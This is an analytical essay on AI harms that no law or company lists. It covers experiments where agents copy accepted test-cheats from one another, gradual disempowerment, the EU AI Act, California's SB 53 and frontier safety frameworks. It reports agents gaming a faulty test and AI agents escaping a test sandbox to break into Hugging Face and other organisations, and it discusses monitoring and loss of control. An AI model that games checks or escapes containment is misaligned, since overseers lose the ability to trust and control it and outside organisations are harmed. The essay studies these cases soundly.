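The note about acceptance explains much of the cheating that happened before any agent had seen a cheat. Of the agents who worked alone and read the note, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no note. Once a cheat was on the record, adding a line that said an audit had reversed its acceptance reduced copying only somewhat, from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not say whether the earlier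 cheat had passed, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend heavily on the task.

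Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The cheat may also show them how to cheat, which would explain why so many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

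The results also do not suggest that more capable models pick up the habit of cheating more easily. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The habit spread because the agents could read one another's graded work. If this counts as a capability-dependent harm, it is because people now run many agents together. The harm was arguably already possible with the older model, but testers who examined agents one at a time could not have seen it.

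### Losing influence gradually

The most ambitious claim about cumulative harm is that people could lose control of their societies without any attack or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People keep them that way partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need workers, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content.

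If AI can do nearly all the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need of its citizens' goodwill than one that taxes their wages. Strikes stop working when the employer can run the plant without the strikers. Companies that grow rich this way can then press for laws and public attitudes that favour still more automation. In a milder outcome, people remain comfortable but decide very little. In a severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

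Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop the change, because economic growth that looks excellent could hide it and pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a related account in which many moderate harms wear society down. These harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the general pattern as smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's account therefore ends in a collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account there may never be a sudden break.

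Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and people hardly organise or fight back, as societies usually have when faced with large technical changes. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps well before the technology is powerful enough to justify either the hopes or the fears, and thinks this conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

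This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, though Jedlička does not show that the people who resist would win. Their chances depend largely on timing, because workers and voters have a lot of leverage while the economy still needs them and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, little afterwards. Nobody has measured how disempowered people in any country already are, and Kulveit and colleagues list estimating this as work still to be done.

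### Capability risk and interaction risk

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) divides these dangers more simply into capability risks, which come from what a system does, and interaction risks, which come from the way its abilities combine with people and institutions. Its example is a program that helps judges decide who gets bail. The program poses a capability risk if it repeats racial bias from the records it was trained on. It poses an interaction risk if judges come to rely on it and gradually hand over their decisions, because the public may then lose faith in the courts.

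Their term "capability risk" covers more than harms that depend on how capable a system is. It includes, for example, the damage done by a biased bail program, which comes from a defect that a very simple program could also have.

The distinction between capability and interaction risks fits gradual disempowerment best, which is almost purely an interaction risk because people could lose their influence even if the systems did exactly what their owners asked. It fits the Hugging Face case only partly, since finding unknown flaws is a capability risk but hundreds of agents pooling what they found is a different kind of risk. It fits Vaid's experiments worst. The harm there plainly comes from interaction between copies of a model, but Allen and colleagues, writing in January 2024, meant AI's interaction with "other biological and social systems".

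In the bail example, a court that removes the bias from its program lowers the capability risk. But judges have more reason to trust a program that is usually right and will probably overrule it less often, so the interaction risk may rise.

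## How legal risk categories treat harms that nobody listed

Software that helps judges is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the maker of a bail program will have to test it for bias. The maker must also help the people overseeing the program stay aware that they may rely on it too much. But the Act has no provision for a slow loss of public faith in the courts.

### The two lists of uses

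The EU AI Act, as the Council adopted it in May 2024, contains two lists of uses. Article 5 bans eight practices, including AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Annex III names high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check.

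The risk-management process in Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks before selling a system, and for any others that show up in data from its use afterwards. Companies therefore have to search for harms that nobody predicted, but only for risks they could reduce by changing the design or giving users better information. This duty does not cover uses that are missing from the Act's list of high-risk uses.

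A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, and it would be unfair to impose such a fine under a rule that just banned "harmful AI". Officials could also use a vague rule to punish products they disliked. A list of banned practices limits their discretion and tells companies in advance what is prohibited.

### Who can add to the lists

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. It left most of these provisions as they were:

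| Part of the Act | What it does | Who can change it | State after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans practices | Parliament and Council | Ten bans instead of eight; the new ones apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Annex III | Lists high-risk uses | The Commission, within the eight headings; Parliament and Council for a new heading | Same list; duties start on 2 December 2027 |
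| Article 3(65) | Defines systemic risk | Parliament and Council | Unchanged |
| Article 51 | Sets out which models pose systemic risk | The Commission can adjust the thresholds | Unchanged |
| Article 112 | Requires regular reviews | Parliament and Council | Unchanged |

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if it falls under one of the eight existing headings and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether people can realistically opt out of its decisions, whether the damage can be reversed, and how much good the system does. It can act before any harm occurs, because "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm also count. But it must still compare the new risk with the old ones, which is hard when there is no record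 from which to estimate either.

If the Commission became worried about programs that private landlords use to screen tenants, it could probably add them, since renting a home fits under access to essential services. It could not do the same for companion chatbots, because none of the eight headings covers friendship. However strong its evidence, it would have to ask Parliament and the Council for a new law.

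This limit is deliberate, because the EU treaties allow legislators to let the Commission change only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and deciding which areas of life to regulate is a political choice. Even when the Commission makes a change within the headings, either Parliament or the Council can block it or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

Article 112 is meant to keep the lists up to date. Once a year, the Commission must consider whether the bans or the high-risk uses need changing and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must also report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new headings. The preamble to the 2026 amendments cites the yearly review to explain the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. But a review can only recommend a new ban, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

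### A second scheme for general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 bill sorted uses into tiers of risk, as Kutterer describes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). This worked for products with an "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the maker intends and describes in its instructions. A program that ranks job applicants has such a purpose, but a general-purpose model could also rank them without its maker having intended it.

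OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, writes that ChatGPT and similar applications nearly derailed it. Legislators kept the lists of uses and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which sorts them into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

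In practice, regulators start with the amount of computing used in training. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. About 25 models had passed that threshold by 2025, according to Carey. A company whose model passes it must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as how many people use it and which tools it can operate.

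A company whose model falls into this group must test it, then assess and reduce any systemic risks it poses. These duties apply whether or not legislators have listed the use, so the Act can cover a harm missing from both lists, provided that the harm counts as systemic.

### Risks that weaker models share

The definition covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so it arguably excludes any harm that a small model could also cause. Carey objects that a model trained with less computing than the threshold could still pose a systemic risk if somebody built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which may not be counted in the figure for training compute.

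The risks that the definition covers also change as models improve. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can talk an amateur through a certain kind of sabotage, and that by 2028 a free model running on a laptop can do it too. More people could then do the damage, but on a strict reading the risk would no longer count as systemic, because it would not require one of the most advanced models.

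Legislators probably didn't intend such an odd result. The Act's preamble lists discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, and much weaker models can contribute to both. This suggests a looser reading, in which a risk counts if greater capability makes it worse. The Commission's power to designate a model because of its impact also supports this reading. But after designation, the company's duty is still to deal with "systemic risks", and that term has the same definition. A company would therefore have a respectable legal argument for leaving a harm common to many models out of its assessment.

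The limit protects small developers, who would struggle with duties written for OpenAI or Google. It would matter less if the rest of the Act covered what these developers build. Carey finds a "blind spot" here because most of the duties fall on the model's maker, while a product built on the model faces little more than transparency rules unless its use is on the high-risk list.

### The Code of Practice

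The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act itself, lists the systemic risks that companies should look for. The Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

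The Code specifies four systemic risks, which every signatory with a model in this group must assess:

- A model could help somebody make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- A model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- A model could help somebody to manipulate large populations, or people who make important decisions.

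Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. A company starts by listing dangers that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code suggests looking at areas such as public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company should draw on research, incidents involving similar models and anything the Commission's AI Office has told it. It then checks each danger against the Act's definition of systemic risk and against warning signs, such as whether the damage would spread quickly or be hard to reverse. It must treat any danger it judges systemic like the four specified risks, by writing scenarios of how the harm could happen, testing the model and deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable.

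This is the most serious attempt in either law to deal with harms that nobody has listed. Its main weakness is that companies have an incentive not to find new risks. A company that identifies a fifth systemic risk has to test for it and justify its safeguards, work that a competitor avoids by finding only the usual four. The AI Office can challenge an inadequate assessment, but it would first need to suspect that something was missing.

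Carey made a similar complaint about the drafts, expecting developers to favour risks they could measure technically. One draft moved risks to fundamental rights into a section that companies only had to consider. The final Code requires companies to look for five kinds of danger, including danger to fundamental rights, but none of the four compulsory risks is mainly about those rights.

The 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. They also remove the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the Code has only limited legal effect.

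Carey argues more broadly that the EU has written its own uncertainty into law, because the term "systemic risk" gives an impression of control but leaves the hard decisions for later. That is largely true, but precise rules have problems too. Carey recalls EU fishing rules that tried to protect stocks by setting the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned removing the biggest fish, since these may pass on the genes for growing large. The precise rule had tied the law to one theory. An open definition can adapt when the theory changes, though it leaves companies less sure what the law will require of them.

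### California's "single incident"

California chose precision. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

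- It gave expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

The scope of this definition is fairly clear, and developers have less room to argue that a danger falls outside it than they do under the EU's definition. But it leaves out a great deal because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad advice about medicines killed 500 people in 500 different homes, there would be no single incident. If AI agents cheated 200,000 pensioners out of $10,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that it came from 200,000 separate thefts. Lawyers could also dispute whether a month of attacks on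 500 companies is one incident or 500.

Even a single accident that kills many people may fall outside the definition. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant follow a model's mistaken advice and an explosion kills 80 people. Those deaths would not count, because the model did not help with a weapon, act without supervision or escape anyone's control.

There are reasons to limit a law about catastrophes to a "single incident". Investigators can usually work out what caused an explosion or a cyberattack, but they might never agree on how much a chatbot contributed to a rise in loneliness. The law also needs a limited scope, and legislators can address other harms in other laws. In 2025, for example, California passed a separate act that requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

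SB 53 is harder to extend than the EU's list of high-risk uses because only the legislature can change its definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Four harms under both laws

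The table applies both laws to four harms, chosen to range from sudden to gradual.

| Harm | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds software flaws automatically and attackers use them | Covered. The Code names this as part of cyber offence | Covered only if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control, and the damage could pass the threshold |
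| AI agents break into another company's computers during internal testing | Disputed. The Act exempts research before release but also covers risks from development | The risk is covered, since developers must address internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion itself fell far below the threshold |
| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Mostly not covered. Bans on manipulation and exploitation may apply to the worst products | Not covered |
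| People gradually lose influence over the economy and the state | Not covered as a whole. Some uses that contribute to it are high-risk | Not covered |

Automated discovery of software flaws is the easiest of the four for EU law to handle, because the Code's drafters anticipated it. SB 53 covers only part of it. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws and then directed the attack itself, the gang's human oversight would put the attack outside the law's definition.

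The risk category of an app that could foster emotional dependence can depend on how the app detects emotions. Annex III includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A companion app that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages would not be. Both would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

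Article 5 might apply to an app that deliberately exploits lonely teenagers. A regulator would have to show that the app materially distorted their behavior and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That would be difficult if users stopped seeing their friends simply because the app was pleasant company. The Code suggests considering risks to public mental health, but small models can be pleasant company too, so a developer could reply that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

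Gradual loss of influence is harder still. The Act regulates AI in hiring, public benefits, courts and elections, which may slow the process in places. But all of those systems could comply fully while people lost leverage as workers and voters. The Code's "loss of control" category does not help much either, because it covers cases where people can no longer direct or shut down a model. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the models might do exactly what their owners ask. A developer could still identify the concentration of power as a systemic risk, but could do little about it alone, because the harm would come from thousands of organisations each making a sensible decision to automate.

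### Whether the Act applies before release

The Hugging Face intrusion may give the EU its first real test of these rules. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the real internet, and that the models got in by fairly simple means, such as guessing weak passwords.

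Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. An official said at the time that the incidents showed why developers need proper monitoring, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" by early December and was still studying the answers.

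The companies' best defence is the Act's research exemption. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before release. Legislators wanted to let scientists experiment without filling in forms for every prototype, and they probably assumed that an unreleased model could not harm anyone outside the company.

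However, Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. That phrase would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. Companies must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk criteria, and they can learn this before the model is finished. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

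A lawyer for the companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to models that the Act covers, so the risks of development become relevant once a model is on sale. On that reading, the exemption would protect tests of unreleased models but not tests of models already on the market. The Act never exempts testing in "real-world conditions", but that rule fits these cases badly because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies had meant their agents to stay inside one.

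The wording of the exemption seems to favour the companies, while the purpose of Article 55 favours the Commission. The dates are also a problem, because the duties on models have applied since August 2025 but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the attacks. If it finds a breach and can impose a fine, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

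The exemption is a different kind of gap from a missing item on a list. Cyberattacks and loss of control were both in the Code a year before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but legislators had not clearly settled whether the duties applied at that stage of a model's life.

### How long an amendment takes

Defenders of lists reply that legislators can amend them. The ban on sexual deepfakes is the first real evidence of how long that takes. The Commission proposed the wider package, mainly to simplify the Act, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was about five weeks before Grok's image-editing feature appeared. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and the agreed text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*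 (2026). The Council adopted the text on 29 June, the law came into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

It took just over eight months to get from the proposal to a law in force, and a little over a year until the deepfake ban applied. The ordinary procedure probably can't go much faster, since the ban had wide support and a suitable bill was already going through Parliament. The original Act took more than three years. A ban on a subtler harm, with no scandal behind it and no bill to attach it to, would probably take longer than the deepfake ban.

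Adding a high-risk use under an existing heading should be quicker. Once the Commission has consulted experts and adopted the change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. But a use added today would carry no high-risk duties before December 2027. The package that added the two bans also postponed the duties for everything in Annex III by 16 months, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

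## How AI companies choose which risks to track

AI companies can add risks to their own lists, or remove them, much faster than the EU can change a law, because they don't need a vote in parliament. In 2023, OpenAI began tracking the risk that its models could manipulate people. It dropped that risk sixteen months later, then put it on a different list to meet new legal duties.

### How a safety framework works

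In a frontier safety framework, a company publishes which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The three "tracked categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces stronger models.

OpenAI begins each risk category with a threat model, a description of who or what might cause severe harm and how an AI model would make it possible. It then sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, for example by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route, for example by helping an expert create a new germ as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI promises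 safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

OpenAI runs automated tests first because it releases models too often for experts to study each one at length. Staff decide in advance which score will suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

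Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of this material in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

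A committee of OpenAI managers reviews test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI therefore chooses which risks to track, picks the tests and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, though it may ask outsiders for help. It may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, conclude that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

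Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar methods. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework, and its thresholds have focused on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because competitors were not stopping. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers cyberattacks. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

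### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
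- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Suppose a small gang uses a model to find unknown flaws in power station software and cuts off electricity in several countries for weeks. Suppose also that, over fifteen years, tens of millions of people start spending their evenings with chatbots instead of friends, and this isolation shortens thousands of lives.

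| Criterion | Attack on power stations | Dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, though people disagree about how harmful it is |
| Measurable | Yes. Staff can test whether a model finds and exploits flaws | Doubtful. A test before release can't measure what years of use do |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, in total |
| Net new | Yes, for a small gang | Probably. No tool in 2021 could keep so many people company so cheaply |
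| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | No. It builds up slowly, and people could still reverse much of it |

The last criterion excludes the chatbot case however many people it harms. The reasoning is sensible, since a company can release a product, watch for slow and reversible harms, and correct them. Setting a threshold in advance therefore matters most for harms that can't be corrected later. But this approach requires somebody to watch for the slow harms and to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changed in those fifteen years.

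Kulveit and colleagues think people might be unable to reverse gradual disempowerment, so it could pass the last criterion as "irremediable". But it would probably fail on measurability, because no test of a single model can show how thousands of organisations will use it.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It had four levels:

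| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a poor article |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as a typical newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Persuade about as well as someone who changes opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk was still rated above Medium with its safeguards in place. One test it sketched would measure whether long conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs more when the friend was an AI model than when it was a human. Another would check whether a model could write a message that tricked employees into giving away their passwords.

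In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain how persuasion fell short. Its 2023 framework had already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals", yet it included persuasion. Persuasion does not obviously fail the "net new" test either. Propaganda is old, but the test counts a large change in cost, and OpenAI worried in 2023 that models would make persuasive material almost free to produce.

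*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion risks to OpenAI's Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework uses the Code's four risk categories, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets capability tiers for the other three categories, but does neither for manipulation. The manipulation category is therefore less detailed than the persuasion category OpenAI wrote voluntarily in 2023. The framework defines harmful manipulation and states a preference for monitoring after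 release, but sets no level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

The two current frameworks also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. The legal framework includes California's threshold of $1 billion in damage, and the threshold in the Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher.

### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI said in 2023 that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns", in which its Preparedness team would follow new research, watch for misuse and argue for new categories as risks emerged. The team was to report monthly to the company's leaders and board.

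OpenAI's 2023 framework included a sample scorecard that rated unknown unknowns "Low", both before and after safeguards. OpenAI marked every score as illustrative, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could support a "Low" rating for risks no one has identified. Barnard raised the same difficulty with Savage in 1962, when he asked what anyone could predict from the hypothesis "something else".

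Looking for unknown risks was one of five main elements of the 2023 framework. The 2025 version has four elements, and this is not among them. OpenAI promises instead to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, with help from outside experts. It also added "research categories" for abilities that do not yet meet the five criteria:

- carrying out long tasks without a person directing them
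- deliberately doing badly on tests
- surviving and copying itself without help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

This work is useful because OpenAI could move one of these abilities to the tracked list before it does any damage. But all five were familiar worries by 2025. OpenAI may still be looking for unfamiliar risks, though that search is no longer a separate part of its published plan.

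### Orphan risks

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, found that sudden, quantifiable risks appear throughout. Harmful manipulation appears where the law requires companies to discuss it but is missing from most of the frameworks they chose for themselves. (Maynard developed the study from a draft written with Anthropic's model Fable 5, then spent three days rewriting it without the model.)

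Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI openly uses measurability and severity as criteria, but does not list auditability (roughly, whether someone can check the company's work) or competitive cost (what the company would lose to its rivals by acting).

Competitive cost is the hardest filter to demonstrate, because no company is likely to write that it left out a risk to save money. OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's decision of February 2026 suggest that rivalry affects how strictly companies treat the risks they list, but not that it affects which risks they list. Still, limiting a model's persuasive ability could be expensive in a way that limiting its ability to help make germs is not, because many customers pay for models that write good advertisements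 and speeches.

A risk that passes none of these filters may become what Maynard calls an orphan risk, one that matters but no institution takes charge of. Persuasion is the main example. Maynard accepts that OpenAI kept working on it after April 2025, but the work was discretionary because OpenAI had published no thresholds for it and no binding commitment to respond. "Orphan" is a little strong for persuasion, since OpenAI's misuse investigators were still handling it. The term better fits dependence on chatbots or a slow loss of human influence, since no single company could take charge of either.

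Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those regulators choose for it. On this account, persuasion returned in 2026 because the law had changed, and there is little evidence that manipulation had become more likely. OpenAI's description of its legal framework supports this. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it added manipulation to its own framework. But it did so two months after the EU published the Code of Practice, so the law may have influenced that decision too.

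### The case for a short list

OpenAI had defended tracking a short list of risks before Maynard's study appeared. In 2023 it wanted to "go deep" in a few categories, because each needs its own specialists, tests and safeguards. In 2025 it said its high bar for severity let it give the worst risks the attention they deserve, while other teams handled less severe ones. A company that set thresholds for forty risks might well test all of them badly.

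OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for state bills on labelling AI-made content. In 2026 it added that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is a fair point about influence campaigns, because whether a network of fake accounts changes an election depends on the accounts, the audience and the timing, which are all missing from a laboratory test.

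OpenAI could keep its three tracked categories and still publish commitments on other risks, such as how quickly it will act when it finds an influence campaign and what it will report afterwards. The need to concentrate effort explains why persuasion has no laboratory threshold, but not why OpenAI makes so few public promises about its other work on persuasion.

### How much confidence the thresholds imply

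Some critics think companies claim too much precision even about the risks they track. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that AI safety tests depend on assumptions, many of which nobody can yet justify well. Testers assume that they have thought of all the important threats, that their test tasks resemble the real danger, and that they have brought out everything the model can do. When a company says its model is below a threshold, it implies that it knows these assumptions are true. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if they can't.

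OpenAI concedes much of this. In 2023 it called its risk levels "speculative", and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a reasonable way to allow for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. It does not help with threats that nobody thought of, because it applies only to the categories a company already tracks.

The demand to halt is much harder to accept. Probably no developer could show today that its list of threats is complete, so the rule would stop frontier AI altogether, an outcome MIRI favours but most governments do not. Making companies publish their assumptions would be a small burden by comparison, and would let outsiders look for gaps.

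### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework again. It wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, while news outlets called this a rewrite. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons for the change: the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

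The main problem was the limited coverage of OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, rather than a missing risk category. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could ruin the company's ability to track every other risk. But most of the framework's tests and safeguards applied when OpenAI was about to release a model or start using it internally, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's monitoring at the time concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools.

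OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, a large expense that OpenAI's rivals may not have.

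OpenAI kept using the thresholds from its April 2025 framework, and on 1 September it judged Astra to be Critical under them. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had also promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it halted only some of the work. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, which was a significant delay. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

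By late September OpenAI wanted developers to write a "safety case" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from training to release, but no new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. The August announcement was about containing and monitoring models during development, and did not mention changing the five criteria or adding any categories.

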